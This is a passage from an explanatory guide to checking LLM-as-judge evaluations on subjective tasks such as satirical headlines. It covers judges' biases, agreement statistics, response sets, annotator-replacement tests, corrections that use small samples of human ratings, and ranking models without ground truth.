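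Differences of taste can't explain the low correlations, because the nine people agreed almost perfectly (average pairwise correlation 0.97). Both judges did best on factual questions (0.59 and 0.68) and poorly on writing (0.16 and 0.13). These judges are weak by current standards, and the responses came from GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, so we can infer little about today's best models from the size of the gap. The study shows that a high rate of repetition is not evidence of agreement with people.

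#### Length

People may prefer longer answers, so a judge overvalues length only if its scores favor longer answers more than people's scores do. In Tiwari's data, human scores correlated with length at 0.16, while the two judges' scores correlated at 0.09 and −0.11, so neither judge overvalued length. An evaluator can also test a judge by padding an output with words that add nothing. Padding the headline about the new emotion to "Local Man Reportedly Discovers Entirely New Emotion, Still Can't Properly Describe It to Others" should lower its score, so a judge that raises it is rewarding length.

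#### Leniency

To measure leniency, the evaluator subtracts the average human score from the average judge score on the same outputs. Tiwari's judges scored 23 and 10 points too high on the 100-point scale. If a judge scores every output too high by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and the evaluator can subtract the excess. But the excess distorts any claim with a threshold, such as "80% of the jokes scored at least 4". If the judge gives nearly every output the top score, subtraction can't recover the differences between them.

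#### The judge's own output

A judge may score its own model's output higher because that output is better, so a test for self-preference also needs human ratings. Suppose a judge gives its own model's jokes an average of 4.6 and a rival's 4.1, while people give them 3.9 and 3.8. The gap is 0.5 in the judge's scores and 0.1 in the human ratings, so the judge favours its own model's jokes by 0.4 points. Removing the model's name from the jokes may not reduce this bias, because a model can favour wording like its own without recognising the source.

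The safest course is to keep a judge away from any comparison that includes its own model or a close relative.

#### A ready-made set of tests

The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source program from the RAND Corporation, automates several such tests. It makes altered copies of outputs with known scores. Copies that differ only in spacing, indentation, length, or wording with the same meaning should keep their original score. Other copies contain a deliberate change that should reverse the verdict. The harness also submits unaltered copies to check whether the judge scores the same text differently.

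Dev and colleagues tested four judges and concluded that layout disturbs judges more than rewording does, but their results only partly support this. When the judges scored student essays from 1 to 6, they gave the expected score, on average, to 60% of reworded essays and 35% to 53% of those with altered layout. But they gave the expected score to just 38% of unaltered copies, so the layout can't be the main problem. Making the essays longer or shorter didn't lower the figure either. On one set of yes/no safety judgements, the judges did worse with altered layout (50% to 62%) than on unaltered copies (68%). On another set, rewording lowered the results more than altered layout did. Most tests used about ten items, too few to settle the question.

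The deliberate changes revealed a more serious weakness. On the two sets of safety judgements, the judges gave the correct new verdict only 50% and 63% of the time. An evaluator can run the same test on jokes by spoiling them and checking whether the scores fall. A judge fails if it scores the spoiled headline "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Describes It Properly" as highly as the original.

### How judges do on matters of taste

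Many tests of judges measure taste and correctness together, so a judge can do well by spotting errors. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Beyond Correctness*. Twenty models wrote stories, poems, scripts, speeches and other texts in English and Chinese. After a filter removed texts with obvious errors, trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (good enough to publish). The resulting test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts. In each pair, at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, and the scores differed by at least a point.

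Fourteen model judges picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues call this statistically indistinguishable from chance, but individual judges differed widely. On the 1,200 English pairs, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro picked the preferred text 68.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, both far better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 picked it in only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too low to be explained by guessing. Its preferences seem to have consistently conflicted with the annotators'.

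Judges that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. The paper's best-known result, that reward models which write out their reasoning reached 81.8%, is a single model's score in English. (A reward model is trained to score outputs, usually so that developers can train other models on its scores.) Two other reward models that write out their reasoning scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, so the reasoning alone can't explain the 81.8%.

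Results also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the preferred English poem 80% of the time but the preferred script only 35%. The percentages imply only 25 pairs of poems and 23 of scripts, so both figures are rough.

All of these pairs had a clear favourite among the annotators. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used 25 human ratings per item to study outputs that divide people, and found that judges' scores were less well calibrated to human ratings on those outputs. This may be partly because outputs that split opinion tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, and any judge has more trouble ordering outputs whose averages are close. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the paper's better-known claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, but doesn't re-examine the result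 about judges.

Judges can also miss meaning that a text only implies. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain in one sentence what speakers meant in 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the explanations, and people rated 60 of them. One speaker had said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this explanation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the astonishment was "not explicitly stated". Another speaker had said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model described extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that explanation a 5, while people gave it 2.22.

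The judge was also lenient, rating all five models higher than people did, by 0.9 points on average, although its criteria differed slightly from theirs. Of the 60 explanations that people rated, it gave 59 a perfect score for coherence, so its coherence scores were useless for telling them apart. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, but with only five models, that could easily be chance. Han and colleagues suggest using such judges to eliminate the weakest models and having people judge the rest. Reading too literally is a particular concern with satire, because the headline seldom states the point of the joke.

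#### Research taste

The judges in those studies are from 2025 or earlier, but newer models also have trouble matching expert taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict experienced researchers' preferences between two proposals for AI safety research. The researchers' preferences serve as the labels because nobody can check in advance how valuable a project will be, even though its value is partly a matter of fact.

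Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by comparing the two pairs' preferences. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% among revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Some of the early disagreements came from simple misreadings. Keeping only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised agreement to 77% and left 92 comparisons.

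The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and nearly all the others were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 comparisons, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

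Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 comparisons between proposals for different research questions. This implies that it got only about four of the other 18 comparisons right, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging such pairs focus too much on how well each proposal answers the question.

The comparison with people is somewhat uneven because the researchers discussed the proposals before settling their scores, while the models judged without discussion. Baig and colleagues also estimated the 77% from scores that could come from a different researcher for each proposal. When they used only the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, human agreement was 83%.

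### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Averaging several people's ratings works well because their errors are usually unrelated. Model judges are less independent because developers train them on overlapping text and tune them on similar human feedback, and evaluators often give them the same rubric. Several judges can therefore make the same mistake on the same item.

Agreement among judges is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each pick the joke that the audience prefers in 70% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of pairs (0.7³) and all three are wrong in 2.7% (0.3³), so a unanimous verdict is correct 93% of the time. Now suppose that on half the pairs, all three respond to the same feature, such as polished wording, and so give the same verdict, which is still correct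 70% of the time. Unanimous verdicts then rise from 37% to 69% of pairs, but only 76% of them are correct.

Adding judges to a panel has the same limit. If each judge's score has error variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* judges has error variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With ρ = 0.5, five judges are only as good as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is better than two.

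Tiwari's results show how large the shared part can be. If the two judges had agreed only because both tracked the human scores, their correlation with each other should have been about 0.28 × 0.34, or 0.09, but it was 0.53. Most of their agreement must have come from something the nine people didn't reward.

Judges from different developers don't necessarily make independent errors. On the English scripts in Ying and colleagues' test, 13 of the 14 judges, which came from six developers, disagreed with the annotators' preference more than half the time. A majority vote of these judges would probably have done worse than a coin toss, though the test had only 23 pairs.

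Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because when two judges disagree, at least one of them must differ from the audience's preference. An evaluator can use disagreements to decide which items to show people first. People should also rate a random sample of the items on which the judges agree, because a mistake that all the judges share won't cause a disagreement.

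## Checking a model judge when there are no correct answers

After people have rated a sample of the jokes, the evaluator has to decide whether the judge's verdicts are close enough to theirs. Evaluators usually reduce the human ratings of each joke to a gold label, normally the majority's verdict, and count how often the judge matches it. Many also compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. For example, *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a paper on software that answers questions about meetings, cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed. It infers that model judges are a reasonably reliable stand-in for people.

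### Why agreement with people can mislead

Suppose people split 70–30 on whether each joke in a set is funny, and the majority finds some of the jokes funny and others not. Two random people agree on a joke if both are in the majority (0.7² = 0.49) or both are in the minority (0.3² = 0.09), so they agree 58% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

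The judge beats human agreement by 12 points only because it always picks the majority's preference. Anyone who guessed what most people like, instead of reporting their own reaction, could do the same, so the higher score doesn't prove better judgement. The possible advantage is largest, at 12.5 points, when jokes split the audience 75–25, and is zero when the audience is unanimous or evenly divided.

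A judge that agrees with people only as often as they agree with each other may be quite bad. On the same set of jokes, it could give the minority verdict 30% of the time and still agree with a random person 58% of the time. One person's verdicts are no better, but evaluators usually want the judge to replace a whole panel, whose average is much more reliable.

Agreement with the majority label is just as hard to interpret. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual people also disagree with that label, so a good rater's score depends on the task. A random person matches the majority 70% of the time when raters split 70–30 on each joke, and 90% of the time when they split 90–10. A judge that scores 80% matches the majority more often than a typical person in the first case, but less often in the second.

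Small panels make labels unreliable. If an audience splits 70–30 on a joke, the majority of three raters drawn at random from it will match the audience's majority only 78% of the time. A judge that always matched the audience's majority would therefore appear to be wrong about 22% of such jokes.

### Forced choice and response sets

Agreement can also mislead because of the way a question is asked. Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice, where the rater must pick exactly one option, with response sets, where the rater marks every reasonable option.

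Suppose raters are asked whether a model's answer about immigration is biased. Among them, 30% think only "yes" is reasonable, 40% think only "no" is, and 30% think both are. If the form forces a choice and the raters who accept both split evenly, 45% will pick "yes". The majority label will be "no", even though 60% of raters consider "yes" reasonable. An evaluator who wants to flag any answer that at least half of raters consider it reasonable to call biased should flag this one, but would miss it by relying on the forced-choice results.

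Guerdan and colleagues describe the step from opinions to forced choices with a table of probabilities called the **translation matrix**. For each response set, it gives the probability that a rater with that set will pick each option.

| When forced to choose | Only "yes" reasonable | Both reasonable | Only "no" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "yes" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Picks "no" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

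Multiplying the "yes" row by the share of raters in each group gives 1 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.40 = 0.45. A separate error matrix gives the chance that a rater marks a different set from the one they would choose when paying attention. The paper proves that the forced-choice results equal the raters' considered response sets multiplied by the error matrix and then by the translation matrix. The proof assumes that all raters make errors at the same rates and resolve indecision in the same way.

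An evaluator usually can't work backwards from the ratings to the response sets. Even if the evaluator knows that undecided raters split evenly and that nobody was careless, a result of 45% "yes" fits infinitely many combinations of opinions. Perhaps nobody was undecided and 45% consider "yes" reasonable, or perhaps 90% were undecided and the other 10% accept only "no", in which case 90% consider "yes" reasonable. To recover the response sets, the evaluator needs a form with a separate option for each of them, such as a clearly defined "either is reasonable", or other information about what raters meant.

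A judge can therefore get a perfect score on forced choices and still have the wrong preferences. The percentages for each judge in this hypothetical comparison come from asking it the same question many times.

| | Only "yes" | Both | Only "no" | Picks "yes" when forced | Considers "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Judge A | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25% | 55% |
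| Judge B | 45% | 0% | 55% | 45% | 45% |

Judge B matches people's forced choices exactly. Judge A seems to be off by 20 points because it always picks "no" when it accepts both ratings as reasonable. But the ratings Judge A accepts are much closer to those people accept, and only Judge A would correctly flag the answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice measures are guaranteed to rank judges in the same order as response-set measures only under a strict condition that seldom holds in practice.

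#### How much the choice of form matters

To see how often this causes trouble, Guerdan and colleagues built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, on qualities such as relevance, fluency and toxicity, and tested nine commercial models as judges. They ranked the judges by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well the top judge on each measure decided which outputs to block and estimated how many had a given quality. Judges selected with forced-choice measures did up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the gap was 34% for five judges rating toxic comments.

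The datasets for these experiments contained only forced choices, so the researchers modelled the response sets people would have given. Their model has one main parameter, β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. Suppose "yes" is the positive option for the immigration answer. 55% of raters picked "no", and 15% of all raters picked "no" but also considered "yes" reasonable, so β is 15/55, or 0.27.

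The judges did answer both kinds of question, ten times per item, so Guerdan and colleagues could estimate β for each judge. The values varied widely, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. The researchers then tried values of β for humans across the range found among the judges.

Measures that reduce each item to one label, such as the share of matches or Cohen's kappa, selected poor judges even when β was small. Measures that compare the full distributions of forced choices worked better. The best of these was a version of Kullback–Leibler divergence that heavily penalises a judge for almost never giving an answer that many people gave. It did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

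The same divergence calculated in the other direction was a poor way to choose a judge of fluency. It ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. Ordinary measures can still work on some tasks. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the judge chosen by kappa was also the best at estimating how common the quality was.

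#### The remedy

The best solution is to collect response sets, which record every option a person accepts, from the start, or to add an option that covers every case of indecision. The evaluator can then compare the share of people who accept each option with the judge's share, and average the squared differences. For the immigration answer, 60% of people accept "yes" and 70% accept "no". Judge A's shares are 55% and 75%, and Judge B's are 45% and 55%, so Judge A has the smaller error.

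An evaluator who already has a large set of forced choices can keep them and add a small set of paired ratings, in which raters give both a forced choice and a response set. Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 paired ratings were enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did. If 45% of raters picked "yes" in the forced choices, and 27% of the raters who picked "no" in the paired ratings also accepted "yes", the evaluator can estimate that 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.27, or 60%, consider "yes" reasonable.

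The 31% comes from simulated human response sets, so it shows how large the problem could be. Nobody yet knows how large it usually is. The simulation also used the same β for every item in a task, although raters are probably more undecided about some answers than others. The remedy with 100 ratings depends on the same simplification. The method also needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply to a score from 1 to 100.

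Response sets suit questions such as "Is this biased?" or "Is this offensive?", where a careful rater may think the criterion allows two answers. They seem less useful for "How funny do you find this?", because most people have only one reaction to a joke.

### Can the judge replace a member of the panel?

An agreement score doesn't show whether the judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether the judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

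Suppose five people and a model judge each rate 100 jokes as funny or not funny. The evaluator leaves out one person and compares that person's ratings, and the judge's, with those of the other four. Suppose three of the four rate a joke funny. If the judge also rates it funny and the left-out person doesn't, the judge agrees with three people and the left-out person agrees with one, so the judge does better on that joke. If the judge and the left-out person give the same rating, they tie.

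Suppose the judge does better on 30 jokes, the left-out rater does better on 22, and they tie on 48. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good on 78% of the jokes and the rater on 70%. A paired *t*-test checks whether this 8-point lead could be due to chance. The test also includes an allowance for the judge, ε, because it is much cheaper than a person. With no allowance, the lead is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). With an allowance of 10 points, the test checks whether the judge is less than 10 points worse than the rater, and the evidence for this is strong (*p* = 0.007).

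The evaluator repeats this for each of the five people and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the datasets.

The evaluator should choose the allowance before seeing the results, because its size can determine whether the judge passes. The allowance also has to reflect how much harm a worse rating would cause. A wide allowance may be fine for sorting draft headlines but not for deciding which jokes are too offensive to publish.

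#### When different people rate different items

This test works only if the same people rate all the items, which is rare in crowd work. Omar and colleagues, including the three researchers who created the original test, developed AltRA-Test for panels that change from item to item. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the judge. By default, the judge passes if the evaluator can be confident that it increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%.

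Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Choosing the best prompting method for each combination raised this to 47%. Results varied widely by task. Every text judge passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed on one about persuasiveness. People had an alpha of 0.31 there, and replacing one of three people with a judge reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.18.

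One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct labels, and people chose the right one 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer, but it can't be checked this way for jokes, which have no correct labels.

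The test works only if people agree at least a little, because its allowance grows with their disagreement. If three people have an alpha of 0.30, replacing one of them with random answers removes the agreement in two of the three pairs, so alpha falls by about 0.20. That exceeds the allowance of 0.07, so the random judge fails. But if people's alpha is 0.06, random answers reduce it by only 0.04, which is within the allowance of 0.094, so the random judge passes. In simulations, random judges began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of people's preferences between two model outputs had an alpha below 0.2.

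A judge can also pass without representing everyone. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters who had different opinions, a judge that followed only the larger group usually passed. The original test has the same bias, since a judge that always gives the most popular verdict will rarely lose to the left-out rater. If enough people from each group have rated every item, the evaluator can run AltRA-Test separately for each group. Otherwise, the evaluator can use a stricter version that also fails any judge that raises the panel's agreement too much. In the main experiment, 49 of the 71 judges that passed raised the panel's agreement. Higher agreement is welcome if disagreement is mostly error, but for jokes it may mean that the judge has hidden real differences of taste.

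### Correcting the judge with a few human ratings

An evaluator can estimate what share of a model's jokes people find funny using a judge that is wrong about some of them, as long as the evaluator knows how far off the judge is on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method based on this idea, **prediction-powered inference**, in 2023.

Suppose a model judge rates 40% of 1,000 jokes as funny. People also rate a random 100 of these jokes. On those 100, the judge rates 42% as funny and people rate 35% as funny, so the judge's figure is 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 from 40 gives a corrected figure of 33%.

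The corrected figure uses both the human ratings and the judge's ratings. The human ratings alone would give 35%, but the judge rated 42% of the 100 jokes as funny and only 40% of all 1,000, which suggests that the 100 jokes were slightly funnier than the full set.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people about individual jokes, even if its average error stays the same. If it called nine jokes funny that people didn't, and missed two that they did, the corrected figure would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, against 4.8 for the 100 human ratings alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 190 human ratings. If the judge instead called 15 extra jokes funny and missed eight, it would still be 7 points too generous, but the standard error would be 4.7 points, so the 1,000 judge ratings would add almost nothing. Later versions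 of the method give a weak judge less weight, which recovers some of the benefit.

The 100 jokes must be a random sample. Jokes chosen because several judges disagree about them are unusually hard to score, so the average error on them is a poor estimate of the average error on the rest.

The correction also applies only to the model that wrote the jokes. If another model writes in a more polished style that the judge favors, the judge might overrate its jokes by 15 points instead of 7. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method needs fresh human labels for each new model and benchmark, which limits how far it can scale.

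Another option is to estimate the judge's two error rates. In the example with nine false alarms and two misses, the judge labeled 33 of the 35 funny jokes funny (94.3%) and 9 of the 65 others (13.8%). If *p* is the true share of funny jokes, the judge should label 0.943*p* + 0.138(1 − *p*) of all jokes funny. Setting this equal to 0.40 gives *p* = 0.325, close to the 33% from the simpler correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in a more elaborate estimate and lets them vary by kind of output.

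All these methods treat the human ratings as correct. If people rated the immigration answer through a forced-choice question, a correction would move the judge's figure towards 45%, even though 60% consider "yes" reasonable. The evaluator should therefore choose the form of the question before collecting the 100 ratings.

### How many human ratings can a judge save?

There is a limit to how much any correction can gain from a judge. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of ρ with the human ratings, then *n* human ratings combined with unlimited judge ratings are worth at most about

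*n* / (1 − ρ²)

human ratings. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 ratings worth 133, and it takes a correlation of about 0.71 to double their value. The judge that Narayanan compared with experts on news summaries had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61, so it could have made each expert-rated summary worth 1.2 to 1.6. With Tiwari's two judges, at 0.28 and 0.34, the gain would have been about 10%.

When people's tastes differ, even an ideal judge can replace only a small share of individual human ratings. If half of the jokes amuse 70% of people, the other half amuse 30%, and a judge always knows which half a joke belongs to, its verdicts still have a correlation of only 0.4 with those of a random person. It can therefore replace about one human rating in six. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people, and the judge doesn't know who will rate a particular joke. It could replace a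 larger share if each joke were already rated by a large panel, because a panel's average is easier to predict than one person's reaction.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, using the judge cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, whatever the correction method. In practice, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller reductions.

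This matters most for the newest models, which may well be better than any available judge. The condition about accuracy makes sense for questions with correct answers, where both the judge and the model can be wrong. Jokes have no correct answers, so for matters of taste the correlation is the more useful guide. In either case, a judge can help researchers get more out of a budget for human ratings, but they still need the human ratings.

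### Ranking models without any human ratings

Some methods try to do without human ratings altogether by looking for patterns in the votes of several judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model's strength predicts how often it wins. They add a number for each judge. If models *i* and *j* have scores *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, which are the logarithms of their strengths, then the probability that judge *k* prefers *i* is

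1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))).

The number γₖ measures how strongly a difference in scores affects the judge's choices. If one model's strength is 1.5 times the other's, a judge with γ = 1 chooses the stronger one 60% of the time, as in the ordinary model. A judge with γ = 3 chooses it 77% of the time, and one with γ = 0.05 chooses almost at random.

A program fits both the scores and each judge's γ to the votes, without an answer key. A judge whose votes closely follow the ranking that best fits the whole panel gets a high γ and more influence. If a judge's votes look random, its γ is close to zero.

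Weighting judges clearly helps when some of them are just noisy. Xu and colleagues combined six weaker judges with two stronger ones and compared the resulting rankings with one based on their full set of votes. Weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92, although the full ranking also came from the weighted method, which may have favoured weighting. On an early set of Chatbot Arena conversations, weighting raised the correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4 was effectively tied with Claude v1, at 0.728 to 0.725.

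Ignoring the differences between judges can also make a ranking look too certain. In simulations, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score less often as the number of votes grew, because the intervals narrowed while the estimates stayed biased. The weighted model's intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

#### What the votes can identify

Xu and colleagues prove that, as long as the models aren't all equally good, the votes determine the scores and the values of γ except for an arbitrary zero point and scale. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the predicted votes, because they depend only on differences between scores. Doubling every score while halving every γ doesn't change them either, so the zero point and scale can be set by convention.

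Reversing the sign of every score and every γ also leaves the predicted votes unchanged, but it reverses the ranking and implies that every judge prefers the worse model. To exclude this possibility, Xu and colleagues assume that every γ is positive. This assumption about the judges' taste is reasonable for most panels, but the method doesn't test it.

An error shared by all the judges can't be detected, for the same reason. Suppose people prefer model A's jokes to model B's in 60% of pairs, but B's are more polished. Three judges favor polish and prefer B in 65%, 70% and 75% of pairs, while a fourth matches people's preferences and prefers A in 60%. The best fit ranks B first. The most biased judge gets the highest γ, and the only judge that was right gets a γ near zero because its votes contradict the ranking. Collecting more votes would make the result look more certain without correcting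 it.

Xu and colleagues say that γ measures how sharply a judge separates models along the learned ranking, not whether the judge is objectively correct. Their model assumes that judges' errors are independent once the scores and the values of γ are known, and they leave shared biases to future work. In their mixed panel, the two judges with the highest γ, at 3.5 and 2.9, both came from one company, Moonshot AI. The researchers had picked them beforehand as strong judges, so the weights may be right, but two judges with the same tastes would also support each other's votes.

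#### Scores with three or more levels

Vossler and colleagues studied how much an evaluator could learn from judges' scores alone, even with unlimited data, and found that it depends on the scale. With two levels, such as "funny" and "not funny", the evaluator can recover the ranking of models under fairly mild assumptions. The simplest version assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model and says "funny" more often for jokes that are funny than for jokes that aren't.

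Suppose a judge labels 80% of funny jokes and 30% of unfunny jokes as funny. If 50% of model A's jokes and 40% of model B's are funny, the judge will label 55% of A's jokes and 50% of B's as funny. Both figures are too high, but A still ranks above B.

When a scale has three or more levels, even their order can be uncertain. For example, a judge might score jokes as 0 (not funny), 1 (mildly funny) or 2 (very funny), with these results.

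| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Mean if the judge is accurate | Mean if the judge gives 0 to a fifth of mildly funny jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Model B | 35% | 25% | 40% | 1.05 | 1.11 |

If the judge is accurate, B is slightly better. If it is too harsh on mildly funny jokes, A is better, because A writes more of them. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, so collecting more scores from the judge would not show which is correct. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2 because earlier research found that GPT-4's scores on a ten-point scale formed only three groups. The shorter scale sensibly avoids false precision, but this problem can occur even with three levels.

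Vossler and colleagues suggest stating the assumptions about the judge, varying them, and checking whether the ranking changes. If A stays ahead under every plausible assumption, the evaluator can be fairly confident in the ranking. In the table, the ranking depends on an assumption that only human ratings can test.

Even the two-level result fails if the judge's errors differ between models. Suppose the polish of B's jokes leads the judge to approve 90% of the funny ones and 45% of the others. B's approval rate then rises from 50% to 63%, which is higher than A's.

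A small number of human votes can reveal an error like this. In the example with four judges, the three that dominate the ranking prefer B's jokes in 70% of pairs on average. If people compare 100 random pairs and choose B's joke in about 40, their rate is about 30 points lower than the judges' average. The standard error is about five points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

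## Items that cannot be scored reliably

If 60% of an audience prefers joke A to joke B, two separate panels of five people will pick the same winner only 57% of the time, compared with 98% if 90% of the audience prefers A. A method that reports the majority verdict of five raters therefore cannot score the 60–40 pair reliably, because a second panel would often disagree with the first. A method that reports the share of votes from a large panel can score the same pair reliably, since two large panels will both find that about 60% prefer A.

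Whether an item is unscoreable depends on the method, so an evaluator should consider changing the method before discarding the item.

### What to do with a doubtful item

An evaluator can go through these remedies in order and stop at the first that fits.

1. Repair the item if raters lacked context or read the question in different ways. New raters should score the repaired version, because the old ones remember the original.
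2. Add "tie" and "cannot say" if the form forced people to choose. A pair that most raters call a tie has a reliable score, although a forced choice would have made it look like a bitter 50–50 split.
3. Collect more ratings if there are too few to tell a real split from a chance result. Three votes out of five are compatible with a true share anywhere from 15% to 95%, and twelve out of twenty with 36% to 81%. The evaluator should set the maximum number of raters in advance. Someone who keeps adding raters until one side leads by two votes will eventually get that lead, even if the public is evenly divided.
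4. Report the split if careful, well-informed raters still disagree. The score is then "60% prefer A".
5. Pass the item to people if a model judge is unsure of it, or if someone has to make a decision about this particular output. An editor can publish a joke that divides readers evenly, but that decision shouldn't enter the data as a rating.
6. Leave the item out if it is broken beyond repair, such as a headline that stops halfway, or if a prescriptive rubric has no rule that covers it. Exclusion is also right when the evaluation is only about clear cases and its title makes that plain.

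A model judge may be uncertain because it lacks a fact, which it can sometimes find by searching. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this with judges that decided whether answers to trivia questions were correct. A judge first relied on its memory, searched the web and judged again if it was too uncertain, and abstained if it was still too uncertain. With an error limit of 20%, one judge settled about 45% of the answers in a standard trivia set without searching. A judge could use a search to check the border statistics in an answer about immigration, but not to find the correct amount of space to give each side.

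### The case for scoring only clear items

The best argument for exclusion comes from research on labelling language, such as marking which phrases are metaphors. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) divide items into easy ones, on which all raters agree, and hard ones, on which each rater in effect flips a coin. Because a system can match the label of a hard item only by luck, they recommend testing systems only on items that all raters agree on and keeping the hard ones for research on improving the theory behind the labels. A hard item can be added to the test once a better theory settles how to label it.

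In work on metaphor, people who reviewed their own labels after four to eight weeks withdrew some of them, which is some evidence that those labels had been guesses.

Their model also estimates how much noise remains among the agreed items. Suppose two raters label 1,000 items, use both labels equally often, and agree on 900. If they guess by coin flip on some items, their guesses will match about half the time, so the 100 disagreements imply about 100 agreements by chance, or 11% of the agreed items. Allowing for random variation, the model gives an upper limit of 13.8% with 95% confidence. Cohen's kappa for these ratings is 0.8, which many researchers would accept without further checks. For us to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the agreed items are noise, the raters could disagree on at most 33 of the 1,000.

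Lucky agreement is much rarer with five raters, who would all agree only 6.25% of the time if they guessed at random between two labels. If all five agree on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa would probably be about 0.64, which is below the usual cut-off, yet at most 5% of those 660 agreements are due to chance. A dataset with mediocre overall agreement can therefore contain a large subset with very little noise.

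Noise in the kept items also makes small differences between systems unreliable. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that if the labels on 125 of 900 items are effectively coin flips, two equally good systems could differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9%, by luck. They used a very cautious bound. The usual normal approximation, which they mention as an alternative, gives about 16 answers, or 1.8%.

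#### When the excluded items are not coin flips

The argument for excluding hard items holds only if raters' judgments of them are random. For jokes, they often aren't, and excluding these items can change which model wins. In this invented comparison, raters judged 100 pairs of jokes from models X and Y.

| Pairs | Number | X's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| X clearly wins | 33 | 90% |
| Y clearly wins | 27 | 10% |
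| All clear pairs | 60 | 54% |
| Contested pairs | 40 | 42% |
| All pairs | 100 | 49.2% |

X leads with 54% of the votes if the evaluator drops the contested pairs, and trails with 49.2% if they stay in. This could happen if Y takes more risks and its boldest jokes divide the audience but get slightly more than half the votes. Dropping the contested pairs removes exactly those jokes.

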